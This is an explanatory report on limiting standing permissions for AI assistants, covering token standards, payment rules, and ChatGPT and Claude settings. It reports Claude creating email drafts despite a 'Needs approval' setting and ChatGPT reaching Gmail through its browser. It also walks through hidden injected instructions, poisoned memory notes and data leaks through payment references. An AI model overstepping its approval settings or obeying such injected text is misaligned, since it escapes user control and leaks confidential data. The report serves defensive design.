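In their most striking result, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though that action was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed the request marked as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They think a reviewing model made the decision, but they couldn't see inside the product. Little could go wrong with a draft, but a user who picks "Needs approval" would expect the program to ask every time, and the only stricter option was to block the tool.

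In Claude Cowork, a session with permission to delete files in a folder kept that permission, and got it back when the user reopened the session later. ChatGPT's chat mode, by contrast, asked before every action that a permission covered. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance, although OpenAI's help page now lists an "Always allow" option. In agent mode, they found no permissions to set for the remote browser, which gave ChatGPT another unchecked route: it used the browser to open Gmail, which required permission in chat mode.

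### Carrying limits from one service to another

If the assistant's own program checks the record, the limits apply only to actions that pass through that program, so someone who steals the mail token can ignore them. The protection is stronger if the mail service enforces the limits too, but then the record must be sent with the request.

Rich Authorization Requests offers a format for this, a structured description of what the app wants to do. The standard's main example is a payment of 123.50 euros to Merchant A, with the account number. The authorization server shows the user these details, asks for consent and ties them to the token. For the Friday summary, a request might look like this:

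```
{
  "type": "https://mail.example/recurring-send",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "identifier": "user@work.example",
  "recipients": ["daniel.ortiz@client.example"],
  "valid_until": "2027-03-31",
  "max_uses": 12
}
```

The standard defines "type", "actions" and "identifier". The last three fields are invented. Each service decides which fields it accepts, and no mail service is known to accept these. A server must refuse any request that contains a field it doesn't recognize. Otherwise, a server that skipped "max_uses" would issue a broader token than the user intended. An app can also request a scope and a detailed description together, and the service decides how to combine them. An app that requested the full "send mail" scope alongside the description could therefore end up with the broader permission.

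Because each service defines its own fields, there is also no general way to tell whether one request asks for more than another. "Write" may include "read" at one service but not at another. Progent's solver can compare two sets of rules because both use the same small language. Zehavi (2026) notes that the standard gives apps no way to look up which details a service expects, so developers have to arrange this privately. Zehavi's draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would let apps find out automatically.

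Suppose the assistant uses a helper agent to read the project tracker. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how a program can trade one token for another with narrower permissions that works at only one service. The assistant could trade its own token for one that can read the tracker for a minute, and pass only that one to the helper.

With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user. With delegation, it also identifies the program acting for the user, in a field called "act". Delegation is better for the Friday summary because the mail service could then distinguish the assistant's emails from the user's own and apply stricter limits to the assistant. If the assistant passes the job to another program, the "act" field can contain the whole chain of programs, but the receiving service may use only the most recent program in deciding on access.

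The exchange doesn't link the two tokens afterwards. If the user revokes the assistant's access at 15:50, the helper's token may keep working until it expires, unless the service has built its own way to pass on the revocation. A one-minute token makes this a small problem. There is less agreement on how to record the chain of programs. In the Internet-Draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that no consistent format exists for describing who acts for whom across different kinds of token. In another Internet-Draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found no common rules for preserving the chain through several exchanges, and proposed six alternative ways to do it.

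*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a kind of token, called a macaroon, that lets its holder add limits without contacting the issuer. Nobody can remove a limit afterwards. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that anyone with the key can use to turn a message into a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the key.

Suppose the mail service has a secret key K and issues a macaroon for the user's mailbox with the label "id". The signatures are:

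- s₀ = HMAC(K, id)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "recipient is daniel.ortiz@client.example")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before 1 April 2027")

Each signature serves as the key for the next. The user's program receives s₀, adds the two limits and gives the assistant only the label, the limits and s₂. The assistant can add a further limit, such as "before 17:00 today", by using s₂ as the key, and pass the result to a helper. To remove the date, the assistant would need s₁, which it never received and can't calculate from s₂. When a request arrives, the mail service starts from K, recalculates the chain and checks every limit, rejecting the request if it can't confirm one. If two limits concern the same thing, such as two end dates, both must hold.

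A limit can also require fresh proof from another service. For example, the user's program could add a limit that requires a current confirmation from a page where the user can pause the permission, with each confirmation lasting one minute. If the user pressed pause at 15:50, the page would stop issuing confirmations. The last one would expire before 16:00, so the 16:00 email would fail without anyone changing the macaroon.

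All this depends on the mail service, because only the service that issued a macaroon can check it. The service has to recognize "recipient" as a restriction and count uses if they are limited. Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it within its limits, as with an ordinary token. Madden (2024) shows in a set of slides that macaroons can work alongside OAuth but points out that they have no formal standard. For Gmail and Outlook, whose scopes don't limit recipients, the assistant's own program still has to do most of the checking.

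### Why content is the hard limit

Fixed code can check three of the four limits almost completely. Time is the easiest, since the program needs only a reliable clock, a named time zone and the log. For the channel, the program checks that the action exactly matches one line of the record. Comparing the action's recipients with the permitted ones is simple once the program has worked out who a list, a link or a shared file reaches.

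Content is different because the user cares about its meaning, but fixed code can still check it in two cases. If the user approved an exact email, the program compares hashes. If the user approved a template, the program checks that the fixed words are unchanged and that each field has an allowed value. This check would stop the sentence "Phase two will cost £48,000" because the template has no place for it.

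But suppose a colleague renames a milestone in the tracker to "Phase two sign-off (£48,000)". The template takes the milestone's name from the tracker, and the name matches exactly, so the program sends the price to Ortiz. A rule against currency signs would catch this, but it would miss "forty-eight thousand" and "the same fee as last year", and it would block a harmless milestone called "Review of the £5m bridge". Thinklio's content rules avoid the problem by covering only things that code can recognize, such as attachments and external links.

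Even a perfect list of forbidden words wouldn't be enough, because the same sentence can be fine for one reader and harmful for another. "Two milestones have moved to April" is routine news for Ortiz but a bargaining point for Okoro, who is about to negotiate the price. The program would need data on what each person already knows and what they might do with the information, and no record contains that.

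A second model can make a rough judgment about such cases, and it can be used safely if it is only allowed to make the decision stricter. Fixed code first checks the recipient, channel, time, uses and template. If all of them pass, the model reads the finished email and can hold it back as a draft for the user, but it can't release anything the code has blocked. A hidden instruction that fooled the model therefore couldn't get an email sent that the record didn't allow. An occasional false alarm would leave Ortiz without his summary on a Friday when the user is on a train. The model would have a good chance of noticing the price in a renamed milestone, but if it missed it, the email would go out.

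## How payment rules bound recurring authority

Banks dealt with recurring permission long before AI assistants existed, because bills fall due even when the customer is busy. The amount of an electricity bill often changes from month to month, much as the text of the Friday summary changes from week to week. Payment rules in the UK, the EU and the US handle such payments differently, and newer systems that let AI assistants buy things draw on similar ideas.

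### Variable payments in the UK

With a variable recurring payment (VRP), a customer lets a licensed payment provider take money from their bank account repeatedly without approving each payment. OBIE's *Variable Recurring Payments (VRPs)*, a 2021 paper by the body that wrote the UK's open banking standards, lists the limits a consent can contain: the payee's name and account number, a maximum for each payment, a maximum total per day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year, an expiry date, and a payment reference. The customer confirms these limits at the bank through strong customer authentication, which requires at least two proofs of identity, such as a phone they own and a fingerprint.

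In one of OBIE's examples, a homeowner lets an electricity supplier take up to £100 a month. The consent names one recipient and one channel, a payment provider drawing on one bank account. The customer sees the limits in advance but not the payments. The provider must notify the customer after each payment and may also do so beforehand. For the Friday summary, this would mean sending the user a short note each week after the email goes out.

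Both the provider and the bank enforce the limits. The provider must not submit a payment outside them, and the bank must reject any it receives and tell the provider which limit the payment broke. If a hidden instruction caused an assistant to try to pay a different account through such a provider, the bank would refuse the payment even if the assistant's check had failed. Gmail and Outlook have no such second check on recipients.

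The limits on amounts still have gaps. A monthly limit of £100 lets the supplier take £100 on the last day of one month and another £100 the next day, because the standard sets no minimum interval between payments. OBIE says that the number or frequency of payments must be fixed or capped, but its list of limits has no field for either, so the supplier could also take the £100 in a hundred payments of £1. Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs* explains that a customer can give several consents for the same payee and that the bank treats each one separately. Two consents of £100 a month therefore allow £200 a month.

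A refund does not restore the allowance. If the supplier takes £100 and returns £60, it can't take another payment until the next month.

The customer can withdraw consent at either the provider or the bank. Withdrawing at the provider deletes the consent, and the customer must set up a new one to resume payments. Withdrawing at the bank cuts off the provider's access, but the customer can later reactivate the same consent with the same limits. Either way, a payment that the provider has already started may still go through, and Open Banking UK notes that banks may handle such payments differently. An assistant could similarly let the user end or pause the Friday summary, and the mail service could have its own stop button.

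Providers must let customers set or edit the limits, and must keep them "sufficiently narrow" for the service. However, providers can leave the expiry date blank, in which case the consent lasts indefinitely. A bank may not cut off access solely because the consent has gone unused, whereas Android removes permissions from unused apps. The provider is responsible for watching for forgotten consents.

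The UK first introduced these payments between a customer's own accounts, where the recipient could do the least harm. Its competition authority required the nine largest banks to support these transfers, known as "sweeping". Payments to businesses depended on contracts between banks and providers until June 2026, when the UK Payments Initiative, an industry group, launched a scheme with a shared rulebook. According to The Paypers' *UK banks and fintechs launch Open Banking payment scheme* (2026), the scheme will first cover payments to government bodies, utilities, charities and financial services, with subscriptions and online shopping to follow. Some limits are compulsory in practice. Modulr's *Creating a cVRP Consent*, one provider's guide for developers, requires a maximum per payment and at least one limit per period. In *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments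 Initiative*, the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, promised a consultation on long-term rules by the end of 2026, subject to new legislation.

### Approval tied to an amount and a payee

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the customer must see the amount and the payee before approving a single online payment. The approval produces a code that works once and becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes.

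This protects only two details from changes between check and use. The regulation doesn't require the code to cover the goods, the delivery date or the payment reference, so a shop could change the order without voiding the approval if the price stayed the same. The hash for the Friday email is stricter because it covers the whole message.

A customer can also approve a batch of payments at once. The code covers the total amount and the list of payees, but the regulation doesn't mention how the total is split between them. A comparable approval for emails would fix the number of messages and the list of recipients but not which message each person received, so Daniel Okoro could get the email meant for Daniel Ortiz if both were on the list.

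Banks may skip strong customer authentication for some payments, and each exemption resembles a different kind of standing permission:

- **Trusted payees.** The customer authenticates when adding a payee to a list, and the bank may then skip authentication for payments to that payee. The exemption sets no maximum amount. For messages, this would be "may send anything to Daniel Ortiz".
- **Recurring payments.** The customer authenticates for the first payment in a series with the same payee and the same amount, and again if they change the series. A weekly email with identical text would qualify, but the Friday summary, with its new figures, would not.
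- **Low-value payments.** The bank may skip authentication for an online payment of up to €30, until the customer has spent €100 or made five such payments since last authenticating. An assistant could similarly send five routine replies and then ask again.

The low-value rule suits assistants that write at irregular times, because the user's next approval depends on what the assistant has done rather than on how much time has passed. It would work badly for the Friday summary, which would stop after the fifth email if the user was away.

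OBIE expects banks to rely mainly on the trusted-payee exemption for VRPs. The VRP consent adds the amount limits that the exemption lacks. The EU text has changed only modestly since 2018, most recently in 2023. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a broader overhaul of payment law in November 2025, so the details may change.

### Notice only outside an agreed range

In the US, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It defines a preauthorized transfer as one that the customer authorizes in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals. The customer must sign the authorization or approve it in an equivalent electronic way, and whoever obtains it must give the customer a copy. If an assistant bought printer toner whenever the office ran low, the payments might fall outside this definition because they would not recur at regular intervals.

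The customer can stop a transfer by telling the bank by phone or in writing at least three business days before it is due. After a phone call, the bank may ask for written confirmation within 14 days. The customer doesn't need the payee's cooperation, which matters if the dispute is with the payee.

If the amount will differ from the previous transfer or from the amount the customer authorized, the payee or the bank must send written notice of the new amount and date at least ten days ahead. The customer has a right to notice of every such change, but the payee or bank can offer to send notice only when the amount falls outside an agreed range, or only when it differs from the last transfer by more than an agreed sum. With a range of $50 to $120, the customer would get notice of a $135 bill but not a $95 one.

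This option would suit the Friday summary because its template contains numbers. The user could set a range of 5 to 30 finished tasks and a maximum change of 10 from the previous week. If three weeks' figures are 14, 16 and 29, all are in range, but the jump from 16 to 29 triggers a notice. If they are 14, 23 and 32, no weekly change exceeds 10, but 32 is out of range. The two rules catch different errors, so the user should set both. Neither would detect that the assistant had read another project's tracker if the figures were similar.

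The program can't give ten days' notice of figures that don't exist until Friday, but it could compile them at 14:00 and notify the user if they look unusual. Under Regulation E, a transfer goes ahead after notice unless the customer stops it. The program should instead save an unusual summary as a draft until the user approves it.

Words don't have ranges, so neither rule would catch a price hidden in a milestone's name.

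The table sets the rules for lasting permission against the four limits, with the amount standing in for content.

| Rule | Recipient | Channel | Time | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK variable payments | One account | One provider and one bank account | End date optional | Maximum per payment and per period |
| EU trusted payee | Anyone on the customer's list | The bank where the customer made the list | No limit | No maximum in the exemption |
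| EU recurring payment | One payee | One series of payments | No end date required | The same each time |
| US preauthorized transfer | One payee | One bank account | Regular intervals, no end date required | Can vary, with notice |

None of these rules requires a permission to end. That is reasonable for electricity payments, since most people want the supply to continue, but not for a permission tied to a project that finishes in March.

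### A purchase while the user is away

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification that Google launched in 2025, uses signed permission records called mandates for purchases by AI assistants. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the assistant has yet to find, while a closed mandate authorizes one specific order. A checkout mandate covers what the assistant may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

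Suppose a user about to board a flight wants two toner cartridges for under £90. Following the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The assistant drafts an open checkout mandate for two cartridges of the right model and an open payment mandate with the £90 budget and the user's chosen card.
2. A separate screen, which must not depend on a language model, shows both mandates to the user. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen signs them. The mandates include the assistant's public key, so a thief without the matching private key can't use them. The payment mandate also contains a hash of the checkout mandate, which prevents anyone from attaching the budget to a different shopping list.
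3. The user leaves. The assistant finds a shop and fills a cart, and the shop signs the finished order, which comes to £84.
4. The assistant creates closed mandates for exactly that order and signs them with its own private key. Hashes tie them to the order and to the open mandates.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the £84 against the open payment mandate and issues a payment token.
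6. The shop checks the order against the checkout mandates and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order.
7. The processor returns a signed receipt for the payment and the shop returns one for the order.

If the order came to £95, the credential provider would refuse to issue the token. If the shop can't determine whether an order meets one of the user's limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact order. This would be the "ask" result in the decision rule for the Friday summary.

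The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the assistant as a possible attacker. It requires the shop, the credential provider and the payment processor to make their checks in fixed code, even if they use language models for other work. The assistant should show each of them only the limits they need to check. The budget is in the payment mandate, which the assistant doesn't normally send to the shop, so the shop has less chance to raise its price to £89.99.

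The weakest safeguard is the one meant to stop an assistant from using the same open mandate for several orders. The specification forbids the assistant to present another mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, but this relies on compliance by the assistant, which the protocol treats as untrusted. The credential provider should therefore keep its own record of which mandates an assistant has used, as the mail program does for the twelve summaries.

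The signature may also prove less than it appears to. In one version of the protocol, the user's own key signs the mandates. In another, the assistant's provider signs with its own key after the user confirms, so the shop has to trust the provider that the user confirmed.

The example flow covers a single purchase, and the specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the assistant finish the task. A monthly toner order would need new mandates each month or a limit that defines how often the order may repeat. Developers can add new types of limit, but each needs an exact way to check it. A limit of "two cartridges" is easy to check, but "good value" would return the decision to a language model.

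### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI started with one-off approvals when it launched ChatGPT Wallet for its always-on dots on 13 November 2026. Before each purchase, the user sees the shop, items, total and selected card, and approves with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*. Each approval creates a record of what the user authorized.

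The card network then issues a token, a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the assistant nor the shop receives the real card number, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. This protects the card if either leaks data, but it doesn't protect a user who approves the wrong item.

Hindustan Times also reports OpenAI's warning that an approved payment doesn't necessarily mean the shop has accepted the order, so the user should check for the shop's confirmation. The approval record and the shop's confirmation are separate evidence, like the approval of an email and its copy in the sent folder. AP2 deals with this by having the shop sign a receipt.

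OpenAI first offered the wallet to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, and by early December had extended it to those on the cheaper Plus plan. Users still had to review and approve every purchase. OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance within a spending limit, a product category or a period of time. None of these limits restricts which shops the assistant can buy from, so permission to spend up to $100 on office supplies this month would cover thousands of sellers, some perhaps fraudulent. Users would benefit from being able to name the shop too.

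### Where the comparison fails

The limits on a payment let the customer calculate the most they can lose. Suppose a customer consents to an electricity supplier taking up to £100 per calendar month from 8 January to 31 March 2027. UK rules reduce the first month's allowance in proportion to the days remaining, so the supplier can take up to £77.42 in January and £100 in each of the next two months. Even if every payment is wrong, the total can't exceed £277.42. The limit of twelve Friday emails doesn't cap the damage in this way, because an email has no amount to limit.

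Payment rules also provide for refunds. Under the UK rules that OBIE describes, a bank that makes an unauthorized payment must refund the customer and can then recover the loss from the payment provider. The customer may also get back charges the payment caused, such as overdraft fees. The bank and the provider therefore have a financial reason to enforce the limits. A mail service that delivers an unwanted email generally owes the user nothing. The user can send a correction or ask Daniel Ortiz to delete the email, but both depend on his goodwill.

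Refund rights are also limited. OBIE's paper treats the customer as having consented to every payment within the agreed limits, so an electricity supplier that takes £100 for a £60 bill has not necessarily taken an unauthorized payment, and the customer has to dispute the bill with the supplier. A generous limit therefore shifts some of the risk to the customer. A similar problem arises when an assistant buys the wrong toner for £84. AP2's specification doesn't cover dispute handling, although its mandates and receipts can serve as evidence. Card protections still apply to eligible purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, but a user who approved the wrong cartridges would usually depend on the shop's returns policy.

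Payments can carry messages too. A VRP consent may fix the payment reference. If it doesn't, the provider supplies the text with each payment. Someone who controlled an assistant with a consent that left the reference open could send a penny to the permitted payee with a confidential figure in the reference. The bank would check the payee and the amount, find both within the limits, and deliver the payment with its text.

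## What current assistants and their makers' policies allow

A bank customer who sets up a variable payment names a payee and a maximum, but a user who wants an assistant to send the Friday summary mostly chooses which apps it can use, which kinds of action it can take in them, and when it has to ask. OpenAI launched its always-on assistants, called dots, on 29 September 2026 and opened them to many more users on 2 December. Dots also let the user write finer limits in ordinary language. How well those limits hold depends on which part of the product applies them.

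### How a dot decides whether to ask

A dot works through the connectors the user has already set up in ChatGPT. Engadget reports that users manage its access through ChatGPT's existing app controls, and that OpenAI adds built-in rules for when a dot may act alone and when it must ask. Users can also write Custom Rules that set which actions need approval. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication that reviewed OpenAI's help pages, these rules can give a dot either more or less freedom to act. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts.

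A Custom Rule for the Friday summary might read: "Send the weekly status template to daniel.ortiz@client.example on Fridays at 16:00 until 31 March 2027. Ask before sending any other email." It contains most of the permission record, and the user can write it in a minute. But the record has a separate field for each limit, which a program can compare with the proposed action. The rule is only text, so something has to judge whether an email with an extra sentence still counts as the template. The rule also covers only email, so the built-in rules apply to a calendar invitation to Daniel Okoro.

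OpenAI presents Custom Rules as a way for users to set their preferences, and it is safest to assume that a dot will usually, but not always, follow them. The separate check could enforce the rules more reliably, but how much more depends on whether it is fixed code or a second model like Auto-review.

Tom's Guide suggests rules that show how much a user has to spell out. Its email rule bars the dot from adding attachments, copying in more people or making commitments without asking, and approval of one message doesn't cover later ones. Under its spending rule, a budget is a limit and not permission to buy. The distinction matters because the same amount can be either. In the payment protocol AP2, a signed budget of £90 for toner authorizes the purchase, while a user who mentions £90 in a chat may only be describing what they could afford.

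The spending rule also has to cover purchases made outside ChatGPT Wallet, which asks for approval and a security check every time. Tom's Guide reports that a dot can also make approved purchases with payment methods already saved on a shop's website.

### Research that can only read

Dots also work without being asked. At regular intervals, a dot reviews earlier conversations, the sources it can access and the information it has about the user, then looks for ways to help, OpenAI's Alexander Embiricos said, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI calls this proactive research and limits it much more strictly than assigned work.

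During proactive research, a dot can read permitted sources and save private notes. Its research tools cannot directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. According to Search Engine Journal, neither a Custom Rule nor the dot itself can lift these restrictions. If the subcontractor's comment in the tracker contains an instruction for any AI system to email the budget, a dot that reads it during proactive research has no tool to send the email.

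The notes are a weaker point. The dot might save one that reads "the client wants the budget attached to status emails", and the Friday task, which can send email, might act on it days later. A note can also cause trouble without an attacker. If the dot reads about the dispute with Daniel's firm on Tuesday and a colleague deletes the comment from the tracker on Wednesday, the dot may still have the information in its notes on Friday.

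At launch, users could not view or edit a dot's individual memories, according to Search Engine Journal. Disconnecting an app stopped new access but did not erase what the dot had already saved from it. Resetting the dot erased its memories, but also its conversations and scheduled tasks, so a user who reset it to remove one bad note would have had to set up the Friday summary again. In December, OpenAI added a view of a dot's current work, where users can review recent results and delete tasks. It also announced a Privacy Center for choosing what dots can access and do, but did not mention editing individual memories. The check on the finished email therefore has to cover all of its text, including anything drawn from the dot's own notes.

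### App permissions shared across products

Outside proactive research, much of what is allowed depends on the settings for connected apps. OpenAI describes four settings, though not every account or app offers all of them. The table shows what each would mean for the Friday summary.

| Setting | Read the project tracker | Make a low-risk change | Send the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
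| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Goes ahead if OpenAI rates it low-risk | Goes ahead | May ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, if the app supports it |

Users can choose a different setting for each connected account, which gives them some control over the channel. For example, a personal mailbox could stay on "Always ask" while a work mailbox has a looser setting. "Allow all actions" is not a standard default for a whole account, but it may be available for a single app or connection, with a warning about elevated risk.

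When ChatGPT asks for approval, the user sees a card that describes the app and the proposed action. Besides "Allow once" and "Always allow", the card may offer "Allow low-risk actions", which approves the action and allows later low-risk actions on the same account without asking again. A user hurrying to send one email can therefore grant a standing permission with the same tap.

OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" as a lasting permission to members of employer-managed workspaces, for connections that ChatGPT makes available automatically, or for actions that need additional safety review. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need this review include sending an email, making a purchase, changing sharing settings, and deleting files. The user may therefore have no option between approving each Friday email and allowing every action on the mailbox, and someone whose employer manages the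 account may not be able to allow every action either.

If an action in a scheduled ChatGPT task needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it, according to OpenAI's help pages. Emails that need approval are therefore delayed when the user is unavailable, for example on a train. The user can't approve twelve emails to one address in advance and have ChatGPT hold anything else for review.

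Search Engine Journal also reports that dots, ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex share plugin permissions, so a setting chosen in one applies in the others. A user might choose a loose setting for email in an ordinary chat, where they read each reply as it appears, and forget that the dot uses the same mailbox overnight. The dot's built-in rules may still require it to ask for approval, but the shared setting has no equivalent of the words "for this task only" in the permission record for the Friday summary.

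### What an employer decides

In a company, an administrator makes many of these choices before the user sees them. OpenAI's guidance separates who can use an app, what the app can do, and when ChatGPT asks before using it. According to an earlier version of that guidance, an administrator can allow all of an app's actions, only the ones that read, or a chosen set.

An administrator who allows only some of an app's actions also decides what happens to actions the app gains later. Suppose a company approves a mail app that can only search and draft, and its maker then adds forwarding. If the administrator has chosen to enable new actions automatically, the assistant can now forward mail, although nobody at the company has considered whether it should. Blocking new actions until someone reviews them prevents this but delays their use.

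OpenAI warns that controls on direct actions do not necessarily restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from synced data, which it has already copied from a connected service. ChatGPT's answers may therefore still include the contents of a folder after an administrator blocks live access to it.

OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which a company's staff build for shared use, let the builder choose which app actions an agent can use and when it asks users for approval. An agent could therefore send an email on a user's behalf without prompting them, because a colleague decided months earlier that no prompt was needed.

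Search Engine Journal reports that administrators of Enterprise workspaces can separately switch off a dot's cloud browser, its cloud computer and that computer's network access. Turning off the browser prevents a dot from using webmail to get around a connector's limits. This workaround has become easier since the launch. In December, OpenAI said that signing in to websites had become smoother and that a dot can, with approval, fill in a login from the user's 1Password vault or ChatGPT's own password manager. The model doesn't see the password, but once a user approves a login to webmail, the account can be used to write to anyone, and only the dot's other rules limit what it sends.

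The Enterprise version began as a beta that was off by default. Since December, dots have been on by default in Enterprise workspaces, so administrators who relied on the original default also need to recheck the setting.

### Asking less often

Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, said at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference that the company had been criticized for very conservative early settings that made dots constantly ask for permission. Infobae reports that he said OpenAI would keep adjusting the settings and acknowledged that it needed to build much finer controls. TechCrunch had found the existing controls coarse, with no way to give a dot read-only access to a cloud drive.

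OpenAI says that in the December version, a dot is less likely to ask for permission the user has already given but still checks before important actions. OpenAI's examples suggest which actions need approval. A dot notices that a TV the user bought is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. It drafts follow-ups to sales prospects, and it drafts an email and waits for approval to send it.

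It is hard to decide what counts as permission already given. If the user said in December, "Send Daniel the summary every Friday", asking again each week is a nuisance. If the user only pressed "Allow once" on 8 January, the assistant has no permission for 15 January, even though the two emails look almost the same. A remark such as "Daniel's always fine with this sort of thing" falls between these cases, but a person would probably not mean it as permission to send him anything.

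A user may be unable to tell whether a change like this has gone too far, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a dot proposes 100 actions, 80 of which the user has already allowed. The old version asks about 60 of those 80 and about 19 of the other 20, so the user gets 79 questions and the dot takes one action without permission. The new version asks about 20 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, so the user gets 38 questions and the dot takes two actions without permission. At half a minute per question, the user saves about 20 minutes and notices the improvement immediately, but may never notice the second unapproved action, or may hear about it from Daniel Ortiz.

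Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the action. Let p be the probability that the user has already allowed it, q the cost of a question and L the harm if the dot acts without permission. Asking is worth the interruption when

(1 − p) × L > q.

If answering a question takes the user half a minute and fixing a misdirected email takes two hours, the dot should ask unless it is more than 99.6% sure it has the right recipient. For a calendar note that the user can fix in a minute, 50% is enough. A general setting that makes a dot ask less about everything will be wrong for one of these actions. Some harms, such as Daniel Okoro learning a price before a negotiation, are hard to measure in minutes and raise the threshold further.

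The finer controls Embiricos described would help. If the user has entered Daniel's address, the dates and the template in a form that the product checks, a dot doesn't have to guess whether the Friday email is allowed. It can send that email without asking and check with the user about everything else.

### The four limits in ChatGPT and dots

The table compares the limits on the Friday summary with what OpenAI provides. "Setting" means the user or administrator chooses an option that the product applies. "Written rule" means the user can express the limit only in words, as a Custom Rule.

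| Limit | ChatGPT with connected apps | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient: only Daniel Ortiz | Not found in the help page on app permissions | Written rule |
| Channel: only the work mailbox | Setting for each connected account | The same shared setting |
| Channel: send email but never invite or share | Setting for some types of action, mostly for administrators | Written rule, on top of the same settings |
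| Time: Fridays at 16:00 | Setting for when a task runs, but not for when the permission works | The same |
| Time: nothing after 31 March | Not found in the help page on app permissions | Written rule |
| Preview: see the email before it goes | Setting, through "Always ask" | Built-in rule to draft and wait, which the user can adjust |

The row on Fridays is the easiest to misread. A schedule determines when the assistant starts the job, but it doesn't stop the assistant from using the mailbox on a Tuesday for another task. If the user deletes the schedule, the app permission remains.

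ChatGPT tasks can run on a schedule or in response to events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, a service where programmers store code. A user could have the summary go out whenever Daniel Ortiz emails to ask for it, but then he, or anyone who could write from his address, would control the timing. A minimum gap between emails would limit how many go out, and the user would have to set it in a written rule.

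Users can share event-triggered tasks, and OpenAI's design handles this carefully. OpenAI says that someone who receives a shared task schedules an independent copy, which uses their own connected apps, account permissions and workspace access. If the user hands the project to a colleague in February, the colleague's copy doesn't get access to the user's mailbox. But the original keeps running until the user stops it, so Ortiz could get two summaries.

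Dots will soon change the channel limit as well, because OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address. A user could then forward it a quote or copy it in on a thread about a meeting. A separate address would help with the Friday summary, because Daniel would see that the message came from an assistant. But other people could also write to the dot. If Ortiz replies to everyone on a thread and asks for "the cost breakdown you mentioned", the dot has to treat the request as coming from an outsider, even though the user started the thread.

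### Settings in other assistants

Other makers' settings also give users more control over the action and the channel than over the recipient. A Claude user who chose "Always allow" for a tool that sends email would be granting a broad permission. In Claude's Chrome extension, the lasting option applies to a whole website. A user who chose it for a webmail site would be allowing more than one kind of action, since people use such sites to send, forward and delete email and to change settings.

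Slackbot's single switch for drafting and sending email and Google's draft-only Gmail connector also limit the type of action. Leaving out the sending tool, as Google does, is easier to trust than a written rule, but it also prevents the assistant from sending the Friday summary.

A setting is also only as reliable as the part of the product that applies it. Claude created drafts without approval in Michael and Roesner's tests, and the same failure could occur with any setting that a model interprets. A table of settings therefore shows what a maker intends users to control, but testing is needed to show whether they can.

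Permission settings also cover only the person who uses the assistant. Infobae reports TechCrunch's comparison with Muse, Meta's assistant, which drew criticism for building profiles of users' relatives and friends, who never agreed to this. Limiting what the assistant can read would help them, but limiting recipients would not, because the assistant can build a profile without sending a message.

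### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Where no setting exists, the outcome depends on how the maker trained the model to behave. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, which ranks instructions by how easily others can change them. Only the Spec itself can set root-level rules. Users can override user-level principles only explicitly, but they can also override guidelines implicitly.

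One change in an updated version of OpenAI's Model Spec directly affects standing permissions. The commentator thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level. A side effect is a consequence of an action beyond what the user asked for. For example, if the Friday email contains a link that Daniel Ortiz can't open, the assistant could fix this by giving everyone at the client, dozens of people, access to the status page.

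At user level, the user can tell the model not to worry about such things. Thezvi regrets the change, although Anthropic's model Opus, when thezvi consulted it, replied that it made no practical difference given what users could already do. That may well be right for a single request, but the wording matters more for a permission that lasts. A waiver has to be explicit, so "Send the Friday summary" doesn't waive the principle, but "Do whatever you need to keep Daniel informed" might. A user tired of questions could easily write that as a Custom Rule in January, and it would still apply when an unforeseen side effect came up in March.

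Under the Spec, the model should also follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions. As thezvi describes it, the model should check with the person if it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection. This could help in the week of the dispute. The template email passes every limit in the permission record, but a model that has read about the dispute could infer that the user might want to wait, which no field in the record could express.

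Interpreting a permission by its spirit can also widen it. Suppose Ortiz is on holiday and his automatic reply names a deputy. The user would probably want the deputy to have the summary, so a model could reasonably decide to send it to her. But the user has never approved her as a recipient, and an attacker could imitate the automatic reply. Relying on the model's judgment is safer when the product lets the model hold an email back and requires fresh approval for anything outside the record.

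Ambiguous instructions need similar care. According to thezvi, the Spec tells the model to cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question if it can, and to seek clarification as needed. Covering both meanings works when a question could refer to either of two cities with the same name. But if the user says "send it to Daniel", the model has to ask which Daniel, because emailing both would send Daniel Okoro the notes on the user's costs.

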